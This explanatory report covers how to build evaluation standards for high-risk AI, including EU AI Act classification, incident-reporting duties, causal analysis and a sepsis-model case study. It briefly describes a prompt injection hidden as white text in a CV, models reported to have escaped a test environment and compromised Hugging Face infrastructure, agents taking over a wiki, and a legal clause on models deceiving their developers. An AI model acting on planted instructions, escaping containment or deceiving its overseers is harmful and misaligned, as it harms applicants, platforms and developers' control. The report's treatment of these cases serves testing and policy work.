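# Building evaluation standards for high-risk AI systems from incident cases and red-teaming

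## What an evaluation standard for high-risk AI is

An evaluation standard for artificial intelligence (AI) is an agreed document that sets out what to test in an AI system, how to test it, and how to report or judge the result. Makers of lifts, toys and medical devices have worked with technical standards for decades, but most standards for AI are recent and many are still drafts. They matter most for high-risk AI systems, which are those whose use can seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Examples include software that helps to control a surgical robot or decides whose job application a recruiter reads.

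The reasons for agreeing on tests are practical. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 article on the OECD's AI policy site, cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report for the finding that current evaluation methods often fail to predict how a system performs in real use. Sometimes the test scores are inflated, and sometimes the test setting differs too much from the real one. The article also argues that companies could work across borders more cheaply if evaluations varied little between regions. Agreement alone would make results comparable and reduce these costs, but it wouldn't correct the results of a bad test that everyone had adopted.

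Much of the vocabulary comes from the European Union, whose AI Act of 2024 ties legal duties to technical standards.

### Two routes to high-risk status

"High-risk" is a legal category in EU law, and an AI system can fall into it in two ways. The first is through product safety law. Under *Article 6*, in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the laws in Annex I, and if that product must also pass an assessment by an outside body before it goes on sale. The Commission's *AI Act* overview gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example.

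The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments to the Act, narrowed this route in July 2026. A component now counts as a safety component if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. A feature that serves only convenience or efficiency does not count. Software that stops a surgical robot's arm from cutting too deep would qualify, while a feature that remembers the surgeon's preferred screen layout presumably would not.

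The other route depends on what people use the system for. *Annex III*, on the site artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Each area covers only particular uses, so software is not high-risk merely because a school uses it. The listed uses include assessing who qualifies for welfare benefits, triaging emergency patients, and filtering job applications, so a CV-screening tool is a convenient example of this route.

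A tool in one of these areas can still fall outside the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for a human assessment. The exception does not apply if the tool profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates them from their personal data. The European Commission's draft guidelines, released for comment in May 2026, include dozens of employment examples. A tool that scores CVs and proposes a "top 5" is high-risk even though the recruiter may override it, because the ranking is a primary input to the decision. A tool that only sorts the contents of CVs into a searchable database is exempt, as is one that checks whether an applicant is a member of the bar. The law firm McCann FitzGerald concludes in *Employment Spotlight* that putting a human in the loop does not by itself change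 a tool's classification. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, first decides whether a tool is exempt. If it considers the tool exempt, it must document why and give the document to the authorities if they ask.

The high-risk rules apply from December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from August 2028 for products.

### Why general-purpose models with systemic risk are separate

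Both routes start from a system's purpose, which works badly for the large language models behind today's chatbots because they have no single purpose. The Act's definition of general-purpose models, which Springlex's *Article 51* reproduces, covers models that perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently and that other companies can build into many different products. Legislators gave these models their own chapter. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service last updated in October 2026, the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

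The strictest duties fall on general-purpose models with systemic risk, the legal category for the most capable ones. These models have "high-impact capabilities", which *Recital 111*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The category therefore changes as the field advances. Because high-impact capabilities are hard to establish in advance, the law presumes them for any model whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A provider can contest the presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that the model does not present a systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge explains in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model itself. When the European Commission published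 *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a handful of companies were developing all the models in this category.

The compute figure is only a proxy. It determines who has the extra duties, but someone still has to test a given model to find out what it can do.

Both sets of rules apply when a company builds a high-risk system on a general-purpose model, as the maker of a CV tool may well do. The tool has to meet the high-risk requirements, and the model has to meet those in the chapter on general-purpose models. Because the tool has a specific task and affects a specific group of people, its testers can check whether it treats applicants properly, while the model's testers have to work out what anyone could make it do.

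### One CV tool, six terms

People use the words law, standard, test method, benchmark, audit and certificate loosely, which causes a lot of confusion about AI testing. To see how they differ, suppose a small company sells a tool that reads CVs, scores each against a job description and shows the recruiter the best five.

According to the European Ombudsman, EU legislators have since 1985 confined product laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards. The AI Act follows that pattern. It requires the company to manage risks, govern its data, keep logs, provide for human oversight, and ensure the tool's accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It does not specify how large a gap between men's and women's scores is too large.

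A standard is an agreed document that turns duties of this kind into something an engineer can carry out. In Europe, the kind that counts legally is the harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, says these standards must contain requirements, because recommendations alone cannot support a claim to have met the law. It also accepts that a standard may not be able to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system, and should instead make providers demonstrate that the ones they picked are appropriate. The finished standard may therefore contain no pass mark for hiring that the maker of the CV tool could use.

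A test method is a procedure for getting a result. The company might take 1,000 CVs, copy each one with only the first name changed from a man's to a woman's, and run every version against the same pool of other applicants. Say that the men's versions reach the top five 300 times and the women's 255 times. The ratio is 255/300, or 0.85. (The numbers are invented.)

If the company publishes the paired CVs, the applicant pools and the counting rule, it has made a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring method that anyone can use to test a comparable tool. If a competitor's tool scored 0.97, the scores would rank the two products, but someone would still have to set and defend a pass mark to determine whether 0.85 is acceptable.

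In an audit, someone compares evidence with stated criteria. An auditor of the CV tool would read the test records, check that the company tested the version it sells, and perhaps rerun part of the test. Auditors may be the company's own staff or outsiders, which greatly affects how much weight their findings deserve.

A certificate is a document in which a certifying body states that a named thing met named criteria on a given date. Anyone who relies on a certificate needs to know what was certified and which criteria it met, and the phrase "certified AI" on a sales page specifies neither.

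EU law also uses the term conformity assessment, which the Act's *Annex VI*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system fulfils the legal requirements. Under *Article 43* in the European Commission's edition, the provider of a hiring tool does this through internal control. It verifies its own quality management system, examines its technical documentation and checks its design and development process, following the steps reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. No notified body, which is an outside assessor designated by a national authority, takes part, so the tool may pass without anyone outside the company examining it. Providers of biometric systems may use internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission.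 Otherwise a notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, and the European Commission's *Annex VII* provides for continuing surveillance afterwards.

Harmonised standards matter because of a rule called the presumption of conformity. If a system meets a harmonised standard whose reference the Commission has published in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, authorities must presume that the system meets the law. *Article 40* on artificialintelligenceact.eu limits this presumption to the legal requirements that the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the presumption as shifting the burden of proof, so that an authority that doubts the system has to disprove its conformity. The presumption is not itself evidence that the tool treats applicants fairly.

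General-purpose models have no equivalent yet. According to the European Parliament's briefing, the Commission had not requested any standards for them by October 2026. The Commission directs their providers to a voluntary Code of Practice, which does not create a presumption of conformity.

### Standards for organisations and standards for systems

Some AI standards cover how an organisation manages itself, and others cover how to test a system. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, is the first kind. It helps a company set up an AI management system, which is roughly the policies, responsibilities and reviews it uses to govern its AI work.

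Suppose the maker of the CV tool holds a certificate against a standard like this. The certifier has found, for example, that the company has a policy on bias, a person in charge of it and a procedure for reviewing test results. All of that can be true whether the tool scores 0.85 or 0.5, so long as staff followed the procedure. The certificate describes the company rather than the tool, which is what affects a rejected applicant.

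A second problem, which the Joint Research Centre observes, is that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, whereas the Act is concerned with harm to individuals. A company may reasonably judge that a modest bias against older applicants poses little risk to its business, even though it harms those applicants, because few of them will learn why they were turned down. For similar reasons, the European Commission did not accept ISO/IEC 42001 as a match for the quality management system that the Act requires, and requested a new standard.

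Process standards are still useful because a test result applies to one version of a tool and becomes outdated unless somebody tracks changes, keeps records and monitors the tool after it is sold. Partly for this reason, the Joint Research Centre gives the quality management system a key role in conformity assessment, and it considers some clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 reusable. Good management does not prove that a product is good, though a buyer or regulator may take it as proof. That mistake is easier to make because the one harmonised standard to appear by October 2026 covers quality management, while those on matters such as accuracy and robustness were still in development.

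ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025) is a good example of a testing standard. This technical specification adapts an older series on software testing to AI and centers on risk-based testing. Testers identify what could go wrong, estimate how severe and how likely each failure is, combine the two into a level of exposure, rank the risks, and only then choose tests to address them. To the usual stages of software testing it adds data quality testing, which examines the data behind the model, and model testing, which examines the model on its own before engineers connect it to the rest of the system. It also separates verification, which confirms that a system meets its specified requirements, from validation, which confirms that it meets the requirements of a particular intended use. A CV tool could pass verification by extracting every job title and date exactly as specified,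 but still rank nurses badly because the specification overlooked how nursing careers progress.

A standard of this kind helps a team choose, design and document tests for a hiring tool, but the team must still decide for itself what could go wrong with the tool and what result is good enough.

### Where the content of the tests comes from

Drafters can fill that list from two main sources. One is past incidents, in which an AI system caused harm, and near misses, in which it could have. If a CV tool has rejected people for employment gaps caused by illness, drafters don't need to argue that the hazard is realistic. But incident records include only the failures that somebody noticed and reported, often in systems that have since changed.

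The other source is red-teaming, in which people or programs act as adversaries and try to bring out harmful or unwanted behaviour. For example, a red team might add white text to a CV, invisible to the recruiter, that instructs the tool's language model to rank that applicant first. Red-teaming can reveal a weakness before it has hurt anyone. But it gives little idea of how often such a failure would happen outside the test, and a resourceful team will find failures that no real applicant would trigger. The two sources partly compensate for each other's weaknesses, which is a good reason to use both.

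Drafters then work through the following steps, roughly in order. They collect incident cases and decide how far to rely on them. From the cases they derive test requirements, each a single clause that specifies a hazard, the test conditions, what to measure and what counts as passing. Next they choose which risks the standard must cover, including some that have not yet caused an incident, and red teams probe systems for them. Drafters then turn the findings into measurements with pass marks and seek agreement on the draft in a standards body. After publication, three jobs remain: making results comparable across providers and countries, deciding who may run the tests, and settling what a regulator does with a pass or a fail.

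## Collecting incident cases and judging how far to rely on them

Drafters who want to base tests on past failures can look for cases in public databases, reports that companies must file by law, and accounts that companies publish voluntarily. These collections leave out different things, and the people who maintain them define "incident" differently.

The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, uses "incident" only for events in which an AI system led to actual harm, and calls an event that could have led to harm a hazard. Its long list of harms includes breaches of labour and intellectual property rights. The EU's AI Act defines "serious incident" but not "incident", according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025). Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also count near misses as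 incidents, and found no consensus definition of the term as of July 2025.

Suppose that for one afternoon a CV-screening tool rejects every applicant with an employment gap, until the recruiter notices and screens them all again. Wei and Heim would call this an incident, the OECD would call it a hazard, and the AI Act would probably not require anyone to report it. A drafter who merges incident collections without checking their definitions will count different things together.

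### Public databases and company disclosures

The best-known public collections are the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies). Wei and Heim describe both as voluntary and crowdsourced, meaning that members of the public submit alleged incidents and the people who run each database decide which to publish. The AI Incident Database covers alleged harms and near-harms involving an AI system, and its editors group press reports of the same event under one number. AIAAIC also covers controversies and simpler kinds of automation.

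The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, launched in 2023, uses software to find and classify news reports of incidents on the web instead of relying on submissions. The two crowdsourced databases each hold well over a thousand cases and the OECD's monitor holds thousands more, but the difference mostly reflects how they collect cases.

Editors can check that a submission fits the database's definition, but they usually can't check whether the newspaper got the story right, because the company holds the evidence. Wei and Heim conclude that these databases often lack the information needed to learn from a failure, and that they lack support from industry and government. Most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society. By contrast, the American directory of dam incidents draws on federal programmes, dam engineers, professional bodies and private collections.

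A company that discloses its own incident has the logs and knows which version was running, but it decides what to publish, using its own definitions, and nobody outside has to check the account first. A disclosure can still be very informative. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that OpenAI then told both the public and the EU's AI Office.

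### Legal duties to report

Legal reporting duties should produce better records than either, because they specify what a report must contain and let an authority ask questions. Most of these duties are new, and Wei and Heim found that, as of November 2025, only China, the EU, California and South Korea had reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) notes that most jurisdictions also lack a standard way of classifying incidents.

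The table sets out four of the main duties as they stood in early December 2026.

| Rule | What to report | Recipient | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems | Market surveillance authority where the incident happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Applies on paper since August 2026, but depends on high-risk rules that start in December 2027 |
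| AI Act, Article 55, with Commitment 9 of the EU code | Serious incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | In force since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents involving frontier models | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a public safety authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
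| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents involving frontier models | New office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect in January 2027 |

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

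The word "indirectly" matters a lot for decision systems, which seldom hurt anyone by themselves. The Commission's draft guidance gives the example of a recruitment system that discards highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, where the employer considers only those who passed the automated check. But the guidance reads the fundamental rights clause narrowly. Breaches are reportable only if they significantly interfere with rights on a large scale, because the Commission doesn't want authorities to receive many reports that need no action. A tool that excludes all women clearly meets this threshold, but it's much less clear whether a tool that puts women in the top five less often than men does.

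Some features of Article 73 help anyone who later wants to build a test. The reporting deadline runs from the day the provider, or the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident, and the first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate and, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities. If providers comply, the version that failed should still exist when somebody wants to examine it.

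For AI in medical devices, however, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, so someone collecting cases of injury from diagnostic software will also need to search the reports that manufacturers file under medical device law.

Drafters cannot yet count on incident reports under Article 73, because providers probably don't have to file any. The July 2026 amendments did not postpone the article, as the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows, so it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the same amendments postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* also suggests that no reports are due yet, since it does not list high-risk systems among the subjects on which enforcement began in August. The Commission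 had not published its final guidance on the article by the summer of 2026 either, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

The duty to report serious incidents already applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act gives little detail beyond "without undue delay", and the voluntary code supplies the rest. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises what a signatory's report must contain, including a timeline, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's role, the corrective actions and a root-cause analysis. The signatory then sends updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. It must also look for incidents in the press, research papers and the public databases, and give users and downstream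 developers a way to report them.

This duty largely excludes near misses. Hennis (2026) explains in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that companies use near misses mainly in their own risk assessments, while the reporting commitment covers serious incidents. The Act doesn't mention near misses. The AI Office's files will therefore mostly contain events that caused harm, and records of the more numerous near misses will stay with the companies.

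The threshold is also uncertain in practice. In September 2026 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report about agents that had taken over a dormant German wiki. It did not say when the report arrived or which article it came under. Hennis doubts that the event met the legal definition, because nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed. A company might still report such an event because doing so carries little legal risk. Under the Commission's reporting template, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes. Bastians and Herbosch consider the Hugging Face incident reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. Until the threshold is clearer, the number of reports will depend partly on how cautious each company's lawyers are.

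California's SB 53 defines critical safety incidents narrowly, as four kinds of event: theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised; loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; and a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The deception clause is unusual because it can apply before anyone has been hurt. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but the state is to publish anonymised summaries from 2027. The summaries may show what kinds of failure occur, but they probably won't include enough detail to reconstruct one.

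### Lessons from industries with longer experience

Other industries have been collecting incidents for decades, and Wei and Heim studied nine of them in the United States: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe a reporting system by seven design choices:

- **Policy goal:** whether the system exists to learn from failures or to hold someone accountable.
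- **Actors:** who submits reports and who receives them.
- **Type of incident:** safety, rights or security.
- **Level of risk materialisation:** how far events must have gone, from a hazard in the system, through a situation that exposes it, to a near miss or actual harm.
- **Enforcement:** whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory.
- **Anonymity:** whether the reporter's identity is open, confidential or hidden even from the recipient.
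- **Post-reporting actions:** whether the recipient shares the information, discloses it, carries out an audit or takes regulatory action.

The choice of goal limits most of the other choices. An engineer is unlikely to volunteer a mistake to an agency that can fine the company for it, so systems that try to serve both learning and accountability are rare. Aviation uses separate systems for the two goals. The voluntary one, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, is part of the Federal Aviation Administration's safety regime, but NASA runs it. NASA has no power over airlines and removes identifying details from the reports. With certain exceptions, the regulator can't use the reports for enforcement. The system has received more than two million reports since it began in 1975.

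NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for American railroads, but only 23 of about 800 companies took part. A trusted recipient evidently isn't enough if companies see little benefit in joining. Several commentators have proposed copying aviation's design for AI, but Wei and Heim suspect that AI may resemble rail more than aviation here, because developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information. Aviation's other voluntary programmes also rely on labour unions, which barely exist in the AI industry.

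Mandatory reporting doesn't depend on goodwill, but it normally covers only severe harm. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Nobody knows whether AI failures follow similar proportions, but if they do, a standard based only on serious incidents would leave out the great majority of useful cases.

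Companies also exploit vague wording. Some American states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws, and companies then failed to report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole. Fear of being sued discourages reports even where the wording is clear. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not demand the reports through legal discovery.

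Several sources together can give quite good coverage. One study estimated that American aviation's reporting systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed, and air traffic staff added details on collisions others had already reported. But bird strikes are unusually easy to recognise, and most safety reporting systems in the nine industries don't accept reports of rights violations, the main concern with hiring and welfare software.

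These findings also have a selection problem because Wei and Heim chose industries that already had robust reporting regimes. Their sample can't be used to estimate how often such regimes fail to get established. They also did not fully compare costs and benefits. The cases are better evidence about which design choices conflict than about how well any particular design would work for AI.

### Why incident counts mislead

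Even a careful collection of cases is a poor basis for comparing systems. The most basic problem is that the databases record failures, but nobody publishes matching figures for how often the systems are used.

Take two CV tools, with invented numbers. System A scored 20 million CVs last year and appears in 40 incident reports. System B scored 1 million and appears in 10. Judged by the count, A looks four times as bad. The rates are:

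- System A: 40 / 20 million = 2 incidents per million CVs
- System B: 10 / 1 million = 10 incidents per million CVs

B is five times as bad as A per use, so a standard that prioritized A's failures because the database contains more of them would rank the two in the wrong order.

And this still assumes that the same share of each tool's incidents came to light. The better estimate is

true rate = reported incidents / (uses × share of incidents reported).

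If A is a household name and journalists hear about half of its incidents, but only a tenth of B's become known, the true rates are 4 and 100 per million, and B's rate is 25 times A's. If the shares are reversed, both tools have a rate of 20 per million. For most AI systems, nobody knows these shares, even roughly.

Reporters are more likely to cover an incident if it involves a famous company, a striking story or a victim who is willing to talk, so a database built from press reports overrepresents such incidents. Its contents also depend on which languages its contributors or software can read.

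Duplicate reports can inflate the incident count. A single failure can produce dozens of articles over several months, with different headlines and sometimes different dates. Editors who group reports by event can catch most duplicates, but software that groups them automatically may split one event into several or merge two that look alike. There is also no obvious rule for what counts as one incident. A faulty update that causes a tool to misjudge applicants at 50 employers could reasonably be counted as one incident or 50.

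Trends in incident counts are also unreliable. A count can rise because systems have become worse, but also because more people use them, newspapers have taken an interest, or a new reporting duty has begun. European reports will presumably jump when the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027, even if the systems haven't changed.

Slow or diffuse harms are the hardest cases to collect. In the invented name-swap test described earlier, the women's versions of the CVs reached the top five less often than the men's. Neither a rejected woman nor the recruiter could tell from her rejection alone that her name had played a part, so they had no event to report. The same applies to a welfare system that makes slightly too many wrong refusals in one district, or a chatbot that gradually worsens some users' mental health. Such harms show up only when someone compares groups or follows people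 over time, so drafters have to look for them in research and audits.

For the same reason, a record with no incidents is weak evidence that a tool is safe. Even if every incident would have come to light, a tool with none in 3,000 uses could still have a failure rate as high as 1 in 1,000. At that rate, it would get through 3,000 uses without an incident about 5% of the time.

One well-documented incident is enough to establish that a failure is possible, however biased the collection it came from, and it often gives some idea of how the failure happened. Drafters should use cases to find hazards and get the frequencies of those hazards from other sources.

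### A coding sheet for one case

The conclusions a case can support depend on how well it is documented, so it helps to record every case in the same form before deciding how to use it. The sheet below has seven fields, and the example is invented.

| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System | Product, provider and underlying model | CV-ranking tool built on another company's language model |
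| Version | Release, settings and date of the event | Release 3.2, March 2026, with a "continuous employment" setting switched on |
| Use | Who used it, for what, on how many people, and whether the provider intended that use | A hospital group ranked 640 applicants for nursing jobs; intended use |
| Harm | Who suffered what, and whether the harm happened or nearly happened | 31 applicants with gaps due to illness got no interview; harm happened |
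| Severity | How serious, how widespread and how reversible | Moderate: lost chances of a job; partly reversible, as some posts were still open |
| Causal evidence | What connects the system to the harm | The hospital removed the gaps and ranked the CVs again; 24 of the 31 reached the shortlist |
| Confidence | How far to trust the record, and why | Medium: the hospital kept its records, but nobody else has repeated the check |

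Press reports leave out the version more often than any other field. According to the EU code's glossary, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a single model can have many versions, which may differ in their training for particular purposes, the tools they can use and their safeguards, so a failure in one may not occur in another. If the version is unknown, the coder should write "unknown" rather than assume it was the latest release.

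A workable test of causation, from the Commission's draft guidance, is whether the harm, in its concrete form, would have occurred without the incident or malfunction. In the example, the second ranking supports a causal link for 24 applicants. The other seven missed the shortlist either way, so the sheet shouldn't list the employment gap as the cause of their rejection. A full causal analysis takes more work, but even this rough check prevents people from exaggerating a case as they retell it.

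Reviewers can rate their confidence in each case on a three-step scale. "High" could mean that logs or an independent investigation confirm the account, "medium" that there is direct evidence from one party or that independent witnesses agree, and "low" that there is only an unconfirmed report. Ten articles that repeat the same news agency story count as one source. Two people should code each case separately and compare their answers, since disagreement usually means that the record is ambiguous or the coding field needs a better definition.

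Severity and confidence need separate entries because people tend to let one influence the other. A report that a triage system contributed to a patient's death may rest on a single anonymous quotation and be less well supported than a report of a trivial formatting error with complete logs. Drafters should keep the triage case, marked as low confidence, because a test may reproduce the failure.

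## Deriving a test requirement from a case

A completed coding sheet describes what went wrong with one product on one occasion. A test requirement has to work for products its drafters have never seen. Getting from one to the other takes six steps:

1. Reconstruct the event. Write a timeline of what the system did, what people did and what they could see at the time, and mark every entry that rests on inference.
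2. Find the causes in the model, in the system around it (settings, data feeds, safeguards) and in the organisation that built or ran it.
3. State the hazard so that it applies beyond the one product.
4. Write test scenarios that could bring the hazard about.
5. Define the measurement: what to count, in which cases and at what moment.
6. Check the test on known systems. The system that failed should fail the test, and a sound one should pass.

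The third step is mostly deciding how broadly to describe the failure. In the invented nursing case, a CV tool ranked applicants low because illness had left gaps in their employment. "Release 3.2 penalises gaps when a certain setting is on" is too narrow because it won't cover the next release, while "The tool is unfair" is too broad to test. A usable version might be "A ranking tool moves an applicant down because of something in their history that reflects illness, disability or caring duties and has no bearing on the job." An engineer can test for that by adding a gap due to illness to one of two identical CVs and comparing their ranks.

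The last step is necessary even when the test already looks reasonable, because a test that every system passes would have missed the original failure, and one they all fail can't help anyone choose between them.

### Methods for finding causes

Root-cause analysis works backwards from the harm. The investigator asks why it happened, then what led to that cause, and continues until reaching something that somebody could change. For example, the investigator might find that the nursing applicants got no interview because the tool ranked them low, that it ranked them low because a setting penalised gaps, and that the hospital left the setting on because the supplier never explained it. This method is quick and suits a well-documented case. But it tends to produce a single chain of causes, and the investigator may stop wherever is convenient. An investigator working for the supplier could stop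 at the hospital's choice of settings, while one working for the hospital could stop at the supplier's failure to explain them.

Fault trees, which engineers at Bell Labs devised in the early 1960s for a missile programme, show how events combine to cause a harm. The analyst puts the harm at the top and breaks it down into events joined by AND or OR. An applicant loses the interview if the tool penalises the gap AND the recruiter reads only the shortlist. If the first happens in 20% of cases and the second in 90%, and the two are independent, the harm occurs in 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% of cases. The tree shows which safeguards must fail together and how much it would help to improve one of them. But the multiplication is wrong if the events share a cause, and AI developers seldom have reliable failure rates to use.

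Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats an accident as a loss of control. The analyst lists the losses to prevent, then draws who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. For every control action, the analyst asks whether harm could follow if the controller fails to take it, takes it when it is unsafe, takes it at the wrong time, or stops too soon or too late. In the nursing case, the recruiter controls the tool through its settings but learns nothing about the people the tool ranks low. The best argument for using STPA on AI is that it can find problems like this one, which would exist even if every component worked as specified. However, STPA is slow, gives no probabilities, and can produce more scenarios than anyone has time to test.

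The methods work well together. Root-cause analysis helps establish what happened, STPA helps define the hazard more broadly than the single case, and a fault tree is worth drawing when several safeguards should have stopped the event.

The official investigation of a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, is a useful precedent for examining all the layers. An Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. In 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board determined that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone. It also found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and it listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, supervision of operators and safety culture among the contributing factors. In April 2020 the standards organisation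 UL published UL 4600, which calls for developers of autonomous vehicles to produce a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. The standard covers some of the same weaknesses, but its publication after the crash doesn't establish that the crash led to it.

### A sepsis predictor tested on outside patients

Sepsis is a severe response to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of health records software, released a model that repeatedly scores each hospital patient's risk of developing sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

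Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction model in 2021, using 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* compares the area under the curve (AUC) of 76–83% that Epic had reported with the 63% that the Michigan team measured. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so random guessing would achieve 50%.

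The alerts looked worse still. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At the threshold the team used, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, which gives:

- cases caught: (2,552 − 1,709) / 2,552 = 843 / 2,552 = 33%
- alerts that were right: 843 / 6,971 = 12%

Staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

The figures differed so much because of how Epic had defined sepsis when training the model. It used cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and hospitals bill differently. It also dated the start of sepsis from the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Singh said the model had in effect learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Some inputs made this worse. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis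 Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) names antibiotics as one of them, and an order for antibiotics is a sign that a doctor already suspects infection. The organisational cause lay partly with the buyers, since health systems commonly install such tools without validating them on their own patients.

Jercich reported at the time, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that Epic disputed the study. Singh himself said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently. This matters to a drafter because the drop to 63% combines a change of patients with a change of definition, and the two headline figures can't show how much each contributed. If a clause required only a test at another hospital, a developer could keep using the definition that gives its model the better score.

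There is evidence that the model's performance depends on both when its data were recorded and which patients it is used on. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, cites an accuracy of 87% that fell to 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% on data from before they ordered a blood culture. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* (Malcom) describes worse performance in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several conditions. Circumstances can also change within one hospital. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) examined alerts before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Michigan's hospital paused its alerts in April 2020 because there were too many.

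The hazard also applies to predictive systems outside sepsis care. A system may perform worse on the people it is used on than in its published results, or may score well only because its inputs already contain the human judgement it should anticipate. A welfare fraud score trained on past investigations could fail in the second way, by flagging claimants whom investigators already suspected.

A requirement for validation at the site of use could then look like this:

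| Part of the requirement | Wording for a medical predictor |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Staff miss cases, or learn to ignore alerts, because the system performs worse on local patients than its published results suggest |
| Test conditions | Before alerts go live, the site runs the system silently on consecutive patients. It fixes a clinical definition of the condition in advance and discards scores produced after a clinician first acted on a suspicion |
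| Measurement | AUC, share of cases caught and alerts per true case, at the alert threshold the site will use, with margins of error and separate results for the main patient groups |
| Passing | The system reaches values that the site or the standard fixed beforehand. The site repeats the test after a new version or a marked change in its patients |

The silent run matters because alerts change behaviour. A doctor who sees one may order the antibiotics and cultures that later count towards a diagnosis of sepsis, and the model then appears to have been right.

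Testers also need to agree on what counts as one prediction. The updated model that Wong, Currey and colleagues tested produces a score every 15 minutes, so they could judge it either once per hospital visit or on every score. At Emory, one of their sites, its AUC was 0.90 by visit but 0.76 by individual score over the whole stay, so a supplier free to choose would presumably advertise the higher figure.

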